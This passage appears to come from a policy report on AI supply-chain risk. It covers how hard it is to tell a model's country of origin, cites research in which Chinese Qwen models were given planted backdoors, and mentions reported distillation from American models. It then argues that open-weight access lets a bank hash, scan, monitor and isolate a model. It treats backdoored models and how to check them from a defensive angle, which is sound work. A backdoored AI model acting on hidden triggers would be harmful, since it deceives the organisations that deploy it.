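It may not be clear which country a model comes from. The backdoored models in *Kerkoporta* began as Chinese Qwen models, but researchers at Microsoft and Northeastern University planted the backdoors. A ban on Chinese models would exclude these models because of who made the originals, but would still admit an American model altered in the same way. Training data also cross borders. In a joint advisory from September 2026, the NSA, CISA and FBI say that six Chinese companies extracted billions of tokens from American models, and that DeepSeek used such campaigns to train two of its own models.

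Access to a model's weights can matter more than the developer's country. The bank can download an open-weight Chinese model, record its hash, scan it, monitor its activations and run it on a machine with no network connection. If the bank can reach an American model only through an online service, it can do none of this, and it cannot confirm that the model it is using is the one it tested. The supplier can offer a contract and outside audits instead, but the bank then has to trust the auditors. Open-weight models can still contain backdoors, and strangers can publish altered copies, so the bank would also need the original developer's signature.
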